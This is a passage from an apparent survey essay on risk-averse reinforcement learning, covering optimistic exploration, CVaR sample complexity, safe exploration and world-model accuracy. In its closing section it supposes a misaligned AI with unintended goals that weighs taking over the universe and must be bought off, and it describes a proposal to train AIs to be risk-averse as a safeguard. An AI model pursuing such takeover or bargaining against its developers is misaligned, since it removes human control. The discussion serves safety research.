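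Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call the side effect pessimistic underexploration. Suppose the robot's critics value the bridge at 1 and 7 and the road at 2.5 and 3.5, while the true averages are 5 for the bridge and 3 for the road. The robot compares the lower estimates, 1 and 2.5, so it takes the road and gathers no data that could settle the critics' disagreement about the bridge. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the policy also narrows around the peak of the lower estimate. If that peak is an error, the agent seldom tries the more distant actions that would reveal it. As in the hot stove effect, an estimate that is too low persists because the agent avoids the actions that would correct it, but here the avoidance can begin without a bad experience.

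Optimistic Actor-Critic, or OAC, keeps the lower estimate for training and explores with an upper one:

$$Q_{UB}=\frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2}+\beta\,\frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the critics' estimates and β sets the optimism. At β = 1 this is the higher of the two estimates, and at β = −1 it is the lower. With β = 1, the robot values the bridge at 7 and the road at 3.5, so it explores the bridge. Once both critics have settled near 5, it prefers the bridge by either estimate.

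For continuous actions, OAC shifts the average action in the direction that increases the upper estimate and leaves the random spread unchanged. It keeps the shift small by limiting how much the exploration policy can differ from the trained policy. The shift also reduces repeated exploration, because ordinary exploration tries actions on both sides of the average equally often, even though recent policies have usually covered one side already. The upper estimate affects the training of the actor and critics only through the data that the agent collects.

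On the hardest of five simulated movement tasks, a walking humanoid, OAC reached an average return of 5,033, against 4,586 for SAC. The gains on the other four tasks were smaller or absent. When Ciosek and colleagues made the exploration policy follow the lower estimate instead, performance fell on the humanoid and changed little on the other tasks. Pessimistic underexploration therefore seems to be a real problem, but more serious on some tasks than on others. A later method, in *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021), starts with optimistic exploration and gradually removes the optimism so that it does not bias the final policy.

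### Optimism about ignorance and caution about chance

McCarthy and colleagues applied the same repair to a risk-averse agent. Their starting point is Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, or WCSAC, the standard algorithm that took neither path in their maze. It keeps rewards and costs separate and maximises the average reward while holding the CVaR of the total cost below a limit d. The policy maximises

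$$Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big)$$

where $Q_R$ is the expected future reward, $Q_C$ is the CVaR of future costs, or tail cost, and λ is a weight that rises while the tail cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Their algorithm, ORAC (Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic), trains its final policy in the same way but uses a separate policy to gather data. Before each action, it computes an upper bound $\hat Q_R$ on the reward, as OAC does. It then computes a lower bound $\hat Q_C$ on the tail cost. Several critics each predict the distribution of costs, quantile by quantile. For each quantile, ORAC subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement from their average prediction, and it then averages the worst quantiles. Next, it adjusts the weight on cost:

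$$\bar\lambda=\max\big(0,\;\lambda-(d-\hat Q_C)\big)$$

Finally, it shifts the average action in the direction that raises $\hat Q_R-\bar\lambda\hat Q_C$. The permitted shift shrinks to zero during training, so the exploration policy gradually merges with the final one.

In the maze, the limit is 5 and the long path always costs 4. Suppose the weight on cost, λ, is 4, and two critics estimate the long path's tail cost at 4 and 8. Their average of 6 is above the limit, which would discourage an ordinary risk-averse agent. The critics' disagreement is 2, and ORAC subtracts twice that from the average to get a lower bound of 2. Because this is 3 below the limit, λ falls from 4 to 1 and the agent has more reason to try the path. The short path costs 2 without the guard and 20 with it. Once both critics have learned that its tail cost is 20, there is no disagreement to subtract, and λ rises from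 4 to 19. ORAC is therefore optimistic about costs it has not yet learned but still averse to randomness it knows about.

McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent ten times with the guard present in 15 per cent of episodes and ten times with the guard present in 10 per cent. The long path is correct in both cases, because the worst 5 per cent of trips on the short path all meet the guard. WCSAC learned the long path in six runs at 15 per cent and three at 10 per cent, while ORAC learned it in ten and eight. Ten runs per setting are few, but the combined difference, 18 of 20 for ORAC against 9 of 20 for WCSAC, is unlikely to be due to chance. Besides optimism, the agents had help from a small bonus that the designers placed in one corner of the maze, because agents in early experiments did not explore the long path enough.

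The advantage was smaller in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot has to avoid obstacles. The limit on the tail cost was 10:

| Task | Costs in the CVaR | WCSAC reward | ORAC reward | WCSAC tail cost | ORAC tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | worst 50% | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Reach goals | worst 25% | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Press buttons | worst 50% | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
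| Press buttons | worst 25% | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the last row, for example, ORAC's reward is higher by 1.1, but rewards varied between runs by more than 3.

In CityLearn, a simulation of energy use in buildings, the agent has to keep a building comfortable and limit its demand on the grid. Power cuts happen at random, whatever the agent does, so it can only prepare for them by charging a battery. WCSAC's reward was −1,418 and ORAC's was −1,299, with tail costs of 700 and 703, both within the limit of 720. A risk-neutral agent had a reward of −606 but a tail cost of 861. Optimistic exploration therefore recovered about 15 per cent of the reward that WCSAC lost relative to the risk-neutral agent. Much of the remaining gap may be unavoidable for any agent that stays within the limit, however well it explores.

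### Optimism for CVaR itself

An agent can also explore optimistically with CVaR as its only objective. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, do this by altering the agent's estimated distribution of returns. If F(x) is the estimated probability of a return of x or less, they replace it, for every x below the highest possible return, with

$$\tilde F(x)=\max\left(0,\;F(x)-\frac{k}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

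where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action and k sets the optimism. This moves some probability from the worst returns to the best possible one, and the amount shrinks as data accumulates.

If the delivery robot has α = 0.2 and k = 0.5 and slips on a tenth of its crossings, the shift after 25 crossings is 0.1, which cancels the whole observed chance of a slip. The bridge's optimistic CVaR is then 10, well above the road's 3, so the robot keeps crossing. After 50 crossings the shift is 0.07, the chance of a slip counts as about 3 per cent, and the optimistic CVaR falls to 2.7, so the robot switches permanently to the road. By then its estimate of the slip rate is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and its decision requires no more precision.

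Keramati and colleagues compared this method with agents that explored by taking occasional random actions. All the agents maximised CVaR at α = 0.25. In one task, a chain of 25 states, the agent could replace a machine at any point or carry on. Replacement was best at the end of the chain, so an agent that always replaced early would never discover this. The optimistic agent quickly reached the best possible CVaR. It also learned faster than the alternatives in a simulation of HIV treatment.

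The most telling test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The researchers tuned the algorithms on one simulated patient and tested them on three others. With optimistic exploration, the share of episodes during learning with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2 to 4.2 per cent for one patient, from 2.3 to 1.4 for another and from 3.3 to 1.7 for the third, because the agent learned a safe policy sooner and spent fewer episodes on bad ones. ORAC also incurred lower costs than WCSAC early in training on the goal-reaching task.

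*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) still uses the principle. The agent learns its reward function from people's preferences between trajectories. The algorithm considers all the reward functions that fit the feedback so far, picks the combination of reward function and policy with the highest CVaR, and follows that policy to produce the next comparison.

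### How much data CVaR requires

A good CVaR agent needs more data than a risk-neutral one, at least in the worst case. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved this for bandits with A arms and K rounds. They measure regret, which is the gap between the CVaR of the best arm and that of the chosen arm, added up over all rounds. For α below one half and enough rounds, no algorithm can guarantee a regret smaller than the order of

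$$\sqrt{\frac{AK}{\alpha}}$$

The corresponding limit for a risk-neutral agent is √(AK), so at α = 0.05, risk aversion multiplies the unavoidable regret by √20, or about 4.5.

The proof uses arms that pay either 1 or 0. At α = 0.05, an arm that fails 5 per cent of the time has a CVaR of 0, because the worst twentieth of its results are all failures. An arm that fails 4 per cent of the time has a CVaR of 0.2, because a fifth of its worst twentieth are successes. The agent needs about 1,900 pulls of an arm before failure rates of 4 and 5 per cent are two standard errors apart. For a risk-neutral agent, a gap of 0.2 might be the difference between success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, which take only about 25 pulls to separate as clearly.

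Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this regret up to logarithmic factors. It adds a bonus to each arm's estimated CVaR, and the main part of the bonus is proportional to 1/√(αN) after N pulls of that arm. This part is about 4.5 times as large at α = 0.05 as at α = 1, so a more risk-averse agent has a stronger incentive to try unfamiliar arms.

This seems to contradict the earlier bandit example, in which an agent with α = 0.5 never tried the unknown arm. That agent applied CVaR to its total reward over all rounds, so its ignorance about the arm counted as risk. Wang and colleagues apply CVaR to the randomness within a single round, then add up the shortfalls across rounds. Under that objective, a disappointing trial can still be worthwhile because the agent can use what it learns to do better in later rounds. A designer who wants a cautious final policy but broad exploration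 should therefore apply the risk measure to randomness within an episode, not to the agent's ignorance.

The same factor of 1/√α appears in the lower bound for full reinforcement learning. In *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023), which covers environments with too many states to list, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best CVaR grows at least in proportion to 1/(αε²).

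Nested CVaR, the step-by-step version, can need far more data. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, who call it iterated CVaR, show that a state can matter a great deal even if the agent hardly ever reaches it. Their upper bound on regret for episodes of H steps contains the factor

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{w}},\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha^{H-1}}}\right)$$

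where w is the lowest probability with which any policy reaches a state that it can reach at all. For five steps and α = 0.05, the second term is 400. If the rarest state comes up once in 10,000 episodes, the first term is 100, and the bound uses that instead. The algorithm gives larger exploration bonuses as α falls, so that the agent pays more attention to rare but dangerous states.

Part of this need for data has nothing to do with exploration. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, assume a simulator that can show the result of any action in any state on request. With S states, A actions and a discount factor γ, they prove that some environments require a number of samples of at least the order of

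$$\frac{(1-\gamma\alpha)\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The risk-neutral requirement is SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the risk-averse requirement is about 1,900 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. The two match only when α is at least γ, which makes the agent almost risk-neutral.

Extreme caution reverses the trend. If α is smaller than the probability of every possible transition, only the worst possible outcome matters, and the agent no longer has to measure how often it happens. Deng and colleagues show that the number of samples needed then depends on the probability of the rarest transition, not on α or the desired accuracy. With a slip rate of 10 per cent, 44 crossings give the robot a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one slip. Once it has seen one, further crossings cannot change its decision, so it never needs to learn whether the rate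 is 10 per cent or 60.

A badly designed CVaR agent may still gather less data than its objective requires, as WCSAC did in the maze.

### Exploring before there is a reward

The most complete separation is reward-free exploration, in which the agent first gathers data without a reward function. The designer then supplies one, and the agent plans from the data without collecting more. *Risk-Sensitive Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Ni, Liu and Lai, 2024) extended this method to risk-averse planning.

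Their agent estimates transition probabilities from its data and keeps an upper bound on the resulting error in its value estimates. For action a in state s at step h of an H-step episode, the bound is

$$E_h(s,a)=\min\left(H,\;H\sqrt{\frac{2b}{n}}+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}E_{h+1}(s',a')\right)$$

where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action there, $\hat P$ is the estimated transition probability and b is a term that grows slowly with n. The square root covers uncertainty about the action itself, and the sum covers uncertainty about the places it leads to. The agent always takes the action with the largest bound. It stops when the bound at the starting state falls to εα/3, where ε is the loss of CVaR that the designer will accept.

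The degree of risk aversion affects only this stopping rule. An agent that will later maximise CVaR at α = 0.05 explores in the same way as one that will maximise the average, but it stops only once its error is 20 times smaller. Data gathered for one value of α is therefore sufficient for any larger value, including α = 1. In this design, a more risk-averse objective leads to better knowledge of the environment, contrary to the common claim.

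Ni, Liu and Lai prove an upper bound on the number of episodes of order S²AH⁴/(ε²α²), and show that any algorithm needs at least order S²AH²/(ε²α) in the worst case. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the upper bound by 400 and the lower bound by 20.

They tested the method in a grid of 21 by 21 cells where 5 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. The agent collected 30,000 transitions without a reward and then planned a route to a rewarding cell. At α = 0.05, its policy achieved a CVaR of 4.26, compared with 4.31 for a policy planned with the true probabilities. At α = 0.95, the two policies achieved 4.95 and 4.96. The test measured only how well the agent acted, so it doesn't show directly how accurate the agent's model was. The theoretical upper limit for this grid at α = 0.05 is about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> episodes even without its constants, so the formula is a poor guide to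 how many episodes a simple environment requires.

### Two planners with the same model

*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest demonstration that an agent can be cautious without knowing less about its world, in an experiment with a planner called RAZER. The agent has to cross a pool of lava by one of three bridges. The top bridge has walls and is the safest but also the longest. The bottom one is shorter and has no walls. The middle one is the shortest, but random gusts of wind can blow the agent off.

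The agent learns an ensemble of five networks, each of which predicts the next state and how much it varies. The average predicted variation measures aleatoric uncertainty, such as the wind, and the disagreement between networks measures epistemic uncertainty. RAZER imagines many sequences of actions and looks for the one that minimises

$$\bar c+w_A\sum_t\sigma^{A}_t-w_E\sum_t\sigma^{E}_t$$

where $\bar c$ is the average predicted cost and $\sigma^A_t$ and $\sigma^E_t$ are the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at step t. A positive $w_A$ makes the agent avoid chance, and a positive $w_E$ makes it seek out what it does not know. Without this separation, a bonus for uncertainty would keep drawing the agent to the windy bridge, whose randomness never goes away.

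The comparison planner, PETS, minimises only the average cost. When it gathered its own data, it found one route, over the bottom bridge, and then repeated it, so its coverage stopped growing. Its experience was narrow even without a risk-averse objective, because its objective did not reward further exploration once it had a solution. With a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, RAZER explored much more of the maze.

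Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same model, trained on data from an exploratory run that covered the whole maze. Over 50 runs, PETS reached the goal only 58 per cent of the time, because it sometimes attempted the windy bridge and fell. RAZER's success rate rose to as high as 96 per cent as its penalty on chance increased, but when the penalty was too large, the agent hardly moved and its performance dropped.

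The agent that barely moves uses the same model that gave a 96 per cent success rate with a smaller penalty, so its failure is entirely due to its objective. Better knowledge also does not always make a risk-neutral agent safer. PETS, which is risk-neutral, stayed off the windy bridge when it had only its own narrow data, but sometimes tried to cross when it had the fuller model.

RAZER penalizes all predicted randomness, including harmless variation, so its penalty resembles a variance penalty rather than CVaR. The experiment shows that a risk-averse planner can use a model trained on exploratory data, but it does not show how well a CVaR planner would do with the same model.

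### When exploration can do lasting harm

Separating exploration from the final objective does not make exploration safe. The robot that took 50 crossings to reject the bridge would slip about five times. If each slip loses 40 points, that loss may be acceptable for a policy the robot will use for years. If a slip destroys the robot, gaining the same knowledge would destroy about five robots, and a single robot has a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving all 50 crossings. Rarer dangers take more trials to measure, although each trial is safer.

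The researchers acknowledge this limit. Keramati and colleagues recommend their method for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for a safe policy after training but does not guarantee safety during training. Reward-free exploration is even more demanding. Any state might matter for a later reward, so the agent has to try dangerous actions as well as safe ones.

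A designer can restrict exploration, for instance by having RAZER reject plans that are too likely to enter a forbidden area. This relies on the agent's model, which is least reliable where the agent has not been. The title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) suggests that exploring safely need not take much more data. Even so, an agent that stays off the bridge gets no direct evidence about it, however many episodes it spends elsewhere. This gap in its knowledge does no harm if the final policy also stays off the bridge, but it may if the task or the limits change.

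When the agent must not take the risk itself, its data has to come from elsewhere. CeSoR, for example, generates extra dangerous conditions in a simulator, and an offline agent can learn from the records of people or other robots. The Bayesian offline agent that waits until after deployment to try an unknown arm still takes that risk in the real environment.

Borrowed data also carries the errors of its source. The robot can learn from a simulator how often it will slip only if the people who built the simulator knew the rate or modelled the ice correctly. If the simulated rate is too high, a CVaR robot may reject a bridge that is safe enough to use, and it will then collect no evidence that the simulator was wrong.

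## Measurements of what cautious agents learn

Experiments on risk-averse agents usually measure performance, but the common claim is about the agents' knowledge. A direct test would train two agents with the same architecture, one to maximise average return and the other to maximise CVaR, then compare how well their models predict a fixed set of situations. A limited search of the literature found no such experiment, so the evidence below is indirect.

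*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained five agents with the same architecture but different attitudes to risk on many two-armed bandits, and recorded which arm each agent preferred in the last of 20 rounds. The agents differed in how much average reward they would give up to avoid a risky arm. Their choices do not show whether they also differed in how accurately they had estimated that arm's rewards.

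The second half, a common test set, can favour one learner over another. In *Safe Active Learning for Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2022), one learner could take only measurements that it predicted would be safe, and 96 per cent of them were. Without this constraint, only 27 per cent were. The study gives the prediction error of the constrained learner but not of the unconstrained one, because the test set contained only safe situations and the unconstrained learner had also explored unsafe ones. Such a test set favours the constrained learner, and a test set full of dangerous situations would have the opposite bias. A direct test of the claim should therefore report error in safe and dangerous situations separately.

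### Explorers that learn more because they avoid traps

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, came closest to a direct test. They simulated a rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It began with a rough height map from satellite data and measured nearby heights more precisely as it moved. Its goal was to learn the map, but it could consider only plans that left it a sufficient chance of returning to its starting point. Moldovan and Abbeel varied this required chance and measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the heights fell, in units of entropy:

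| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the other three, the strictest, at 98 per cent, learned only about a fifth as much as the most lenient, at 70 per cent. The common claim therefore holds between these two rovers, but not between the 98 per cent rover and the one with no requirement.

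An agent can learn more by avoiding some places. Suppose each of the 5,000 squares in the rover's area has a 1 per cent chance of trapping an agent that enters it. An agent that ignores this danger sees about 100 squares before it gets stuck. One that avoids every trap, and needlessly avoids half of the safe squares too, can still see almost 2,500, provided the squares it avoids don't block its way to the others.

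The safety constraint has to account for the rover's uncertainty about the terrain. When the rover calculated safety from its average estimate of the terrain alone, it did as badly as the unconstrained rover, even at the 98 per cent level. The Mars figures appear to come from one run at each level, but Moldovan and Abbeel also found in many randomly generated grid worlds that a safety constraint increased the share of squares explored. However, all their agents had the goal of gathering information, which a CVaR agent lacks unless a designer adds it.

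Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar advantage for agents pursuing a reward. Their agents had to cross a narrow bridge on a 20-by-20 grid. Four per cent of moves went in a random direction, and entering an unsafe square ended the episode. An ordinary Q-learning agent chose the actions, while a second learner kept a Bayesian estimate of where each action might lead and blocked any action whose risk of reaching an unsafe square within two steps might exceed a limit.

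In four of the settings Mitta and colleagues tried, all ten cautious agents learned a nearly optimal route within 150 to 300 episodes. Q-learning without the veto took between 300 and 1,500 episodes, and about half of its runs had not found a good route by then. It entered unsafe squares about 990 times in 1,500 episodes, while the cautious agents' averages ranged from 0.5 to 54 times in 500. In Pacman, where each agent was run only once, Q-learning never won in 1,500 episodes, while two cautious agents reached a 75 per cent success rate after about 300.

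Mitta and colleagues attribute the cautious agents' faster learning to coverage. Q-learning's early episodes ended so soon that it seldom reached the bridge, while the cautious agents stayed alive and saw much more of the grid in each episode. The paper shows visit counts only for individual cautious agents, so the evidence for this explanation is mainly the difference in learning speed. The result is still a plausible counterexample to the inference that cautious behaviour produces narrow data. As in the Mars case, the caution came from a limit on danger, not from a risk-averse return.

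### When the limit is too strict

In another setting, caution impeded learning, as the common claim predicts. Mitta and colleagues gave the second learner no prior information about where actions led and set the risk limit at 1 per cent. These agents crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in 500 episodes, and more than half still had no good route after 1,500. When the limit was 33 per cent, agents with no prior information learned the task in about 200 episodes.

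The failure resembles the hot stove effect, but it can occur without a bad experience. An action can have five outcomes, and an uninformed agent gives each a probability of 1/5. Next to an unsafe square, every action therefore looks too dangerous, so the agent chooses the one that looks least dangerous. At first they all look the same, so it picks one at random. If it stays where it is and nothing happens, its estimate of the chance that staying leads to the unsafe square falls to 1/6, and after n uneventful repetitions to 1/(5 + n). Its estimate for every other action is still 1/5, so it keeps staying and never learns that moving away would be safer. In one run, an agent spent far more time in one such square than anywhere else.

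Inaccurate beliefs can also make an agent safer, so a good safety record is poor evidence that an agent judges the danger accurately. Under one prior, the chance of slipping into a particular neighbouring square was 6.25 per cent, when the true figure was 1 per cent. With the limit on risk at 1 per cent, agents with this prior kept further from the edge and so entered unsafe squares 0.5 times on average, compared with 14.4 times for agents with an accurate prior. They also crossed the bridge slightly less often, 385 times against 407.

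An agent that accepts no risk may learn nothing new. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, trained a model of a fuel-injection system that excessive pressure could damage. They point out that a learner required to be completely safe would never leave the small region where it started.

The clearest evidence that avoiding danger leaves an agent ignorant of it comes from *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). The agents learned which states were unsafe from a person's judgements. Under the standard methods, the person judged only states the agent had visited. These agents tended to avoid unsafe states during training, so they did not learn to recognise them and often crashed afterwards. Under the new method, the person judged hypothetical behaviour instead. On a fixed set of recorded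 trajectories, the resulting model recognised every unsafe state, although the agent had visited none of them during training. The results come from three runs and concern a model of which states are bad, not of what happens next. They support the claim that narrow data leads to poor knowledge, but also show that a designer can supply the missing knowledge without exposing the agent to danger.

### Why wide coverage can still miss the point

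In the rover and bridge studies, seeing more counts as learning more, which is usually reasonable but not always correct. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will either ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. One immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off. The other keeps the display on, showing digits and colours generated by a random rule that the agent already knows.

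Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent with a standard bonus for rarely seen observations always chooses the display if it collects the bonus for at least 64 steps. This agent sees more varied observations than one that chooses to learn about the alarm, but the extra variety contains no information about anything unknown. If exploration were measured by counting different observations, the less informed agent would look like the better explorer.

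### World models trained on another agent's experience

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much narrow data, which a cautious agent may collect, harms a world model. It used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from stored experience and trains its policy on episodes that the model generates. The experiments covered 31 simulated tasks, with a million steps and three runs for most comparisons. None of the agents was risk-averse, so the study is evidence only about how narrow data affects a world model, not about whether caution narrows the data.

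An "active" agent gathered its own data. A "passive" agent gathered none and had the active agent's complete record available from the start of training. A "tandem" agent received the same data as the active agent in the same order and differed only in its networks' random initial values. The passive and tandem agents often performed worse than the active one, and their models made larger errors on the trips they took during testing.

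In a small maze, only the active agent reached the goal. All three agents had learned from the same data, but the places along the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in that data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-correction. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the active agent goes there and collects data that corrects the model. A passive agent cannot do this, so its model still contains the error when testing begins.

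The experiment suggests that a cautious agent that gathers its own data will correct its overestimates this way but, because of the hot stove effect, may not correct its underestimates.

Chen and colleagues measured each model's error on its own agent's trips, not on a common test set. Two identical models would get different scores if their agents went to different places, so a higher error does not prove that a model is worse overall. In a further experiment, the tandem agent received an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step. It still performed much worse than the active agent in some tasks, such as one with a four-legged robot, although the gap was very small in a task with a hopping robot. Part of the lost performance therefore came from the policy, not from missing knowledge.

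The researchers also trained passive agents on "expert" data, the second half of the active agent's record, collected after it had mostly learned the task. This is the closest parallel to a robot that has only taken the safe road. These agents did even worse, and their models made much larger errors during testing, because the data showed only a few ways of doing the task and little about what happens when an agent departs from them.

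Adding exploration helped, but more was not always better. Passive agents trained on a purely exploratory agent's data generally did better than that agent, and in some tasks they matched an active agent trained for the task. In two hard tasks, however, much of the purely exploratory data was irrelevant, so training on it led to much lower scores than training on task data. For a running four-legged robot, an equal mix of task reward and exploration bonus gave better results than the task reward alone.

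A passive agent could also recover most of the lost performance by gathering a tenth of its data itself. In a more selective version, the agent gathered new data only when its model's error on recent test runs was more than 1.35 times its error on the stored data. This version used an average of 5.67 per cent new data across the 31 tasks, with examples ranging from 0.5 per cent in an arcade game to 9.8 per cent in a task where a robot arm moves objects. The agent gathered the new data using its ordinary policy and made no special effort to explore, so a cautious robot doing the same might still learn nothing about the bridge.

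### Predicting the effect of a different action

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, retrained only the part of a trained world model that predicts the next state, each time on a different dataset of 100,000 interactions. One dataset covered the robot's workspace evenly, another contained successful demonstrations, and a third contained demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. The researchers then tested all the models on the same 50 fixed trajectories in two simulated tasks, pushing a cube and inserting a peg.

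They measured the ordinary error in the predicted state and also how well each model predicted the effect of changing an action. If a small change to an action really alters the later state by Δ, and the model predicts a change of $\hat\Delta$, the second error is

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

If a slightly harder push moves the cube 2 cm further and the model predicts 1 cm further, the error is 0.5. If the model places the cube 5 cm too far to the left after both pushes, this measure is unaffected because the two mistakes cancel.

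The models trained on plain and noisy demonstrations had similar errors in the predicted state. But the model trained on noisy demonstrations predicted the effects of changed actions about 16 per cent more accurately for the cube and 48 per cent more accurately for the peg. A likely reason is that a skilled demonstrator nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, so the data don't show what other actions would have done. The model trained on the even sweep was worst on both measures, probably because 100,000 interactions were too few to cover such a large area.

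A cautious agent that always handles a situation in the same way could have the same hidden weakness. Its model might predict the agent's own trips accurately but be wrong about the alternatives, which the agent would need to understand to reconsider its caution. But risk aversion does not always make behaviour this uniform. In experiments by Markowitz and colleagues, mild risk aversion made robots' actions more varied, which might help a world model in the same way as the added noise. The evidence from Gaggar and colleagues is preliminary because they tested only two tasks and no risk-averse agents. They had also expected the noisy data to do best on their new measure.

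### Better predictions without better plans

Even a measured difference in prediction error may make no difference to what an agent does. *Learning from World Feedback*, which also contains the pendulum experiment with an eightfold gap in error, tested this mainly on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among 8 fixed and 4 moving obstacles. Four kinds of world model learned from the same 200 episodes, about 57,000 transitions. The same planner then used each of them for 200 test episodes:

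| World model | Prediction error | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with memory | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Single network without physics | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The most accurate model had about half the error of the least accurate, but the planner earned nearly the same reward with both. A statistical test showed that the three models other than the ensemble were equivalent to within one unit of reward, about a quarter of the typical range. The ensemble, however, predicted better than the single network but led to much worse plans.

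Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, give a theoretical reason why accuracy and performance can separate. Suppose an agent picks the policy that looks best in its model. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the average return it loses by doing so is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(e_1+e_2)$$

where $e_1$ is the model's average error on the states and actions that the truly best policy would visit in the model, and $e_2$ is the same for the policy the agent picked. Errors anywhere else do not matter. If the road really is the delivery robot's best route and the robot takes it, a false belief about the bridge has no effect on this limit. If the bridge is better, that belief counts in full through $e_1$. As a numerical guarantee the formula is weak. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 19,800, and no return can exceed 100,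 so the limit is informative only if the two errors add up to less than about 0.005.

*Learning from World Feedback* also tested whether a model's uncertainty is a good warning of danger. It penalised the planner for actions on which an ensemble of models disagreed, much as MOPO does. As the penalty grew, the number of episodes with a collision rose from 52 to 68 out of 200 (26 to 34 per cent). By a simple statistical test, this increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the penalty helped.

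The disagreement was almost unrelated to how close the robot was to a collision, with a correlation of about 0.11. A model can predict a wall ahead with little uncertainty but be quite uncertain about an empty area it has seldom visited. Penalising uncertainty then pushes the robot towards familiar places, including narrow corridors with moving obstacles. With the same planner and world model, a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1 per cent, and a small network trained on records of past collisions cut them to 14 per cent. The robot's safety therefore depended more on what its objective penalised than on how accurately its model predicted the next state.

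The study limits this conclusion to partially observable environments where costs change abruptly, as they do at a collision. In fully observable environments with smooth dynamics, better predictions do tend to produce better plans. An average error can also hide the mistakes that matter most for safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) warns that errors in a world model can cause a safety filter, which is meant to block dangerous actions, to block safe actions or allow dangerous ones.

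The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends distinguishing prediction failures from failures of the objective, so that engineers do not blame an inaccurate model when the agent had no safety goal. The same distinction is needed for cautious agents. For example, retraining RAZER's model would not have fixed the immobility caused by too large a penalty on randomness.

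## Risk-averse training of language models

The delivery robot has to learn about the bridge by crossing it or by using someone else's records. A language model gets most of its knowledge from other people's records, because in pretraining it learns to predict an enormous amount of text that people have written. Risk-averse training comes after pretraining, so caution cannot narrow the text the model has already learned from.

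Later training could still harm the model's knowledge in three ways. It could erase facts by overwriting the weights that store them, hide facts by making the model withhold them, or stop the model from learning more. Researchers can tell hidden facts from erased ones by changing the prompt or insisting on an answer, which recovers only the hidden facts. To detect a failure to learn, they need to teach new facts to a risk-averse model and an ordinary one and compare the results.

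### A proposal to make AIs risk-averse about resources

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), propose risk aversion as a safeguard against AIs that turn out to have goals their developers did not intend. Suppose such an AI is risk-neutral about money and computing power, and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. Only an offer of more than half the universe would buy its cooperation. Thornley and MacAskill would therefore train AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, ideally according to a utility function such as

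$$u(w)=1-e^{-0.01w}$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This AI would take a sure \$40 over an even chance of \$100, which it values at about \$38. It would also prefer a 51 per cent chance of \$394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe, because its utility can never exceed 1.

A sufficiently risk-averse bandit agent with this kind of exponential utility did not explore at any horizon. By the same calculation, this AI would never risk more than about \$69 of its own money on an experiment with an even chance of success, however large the possible gain. The common claim would apply to this AI if it had to pay for its own research.

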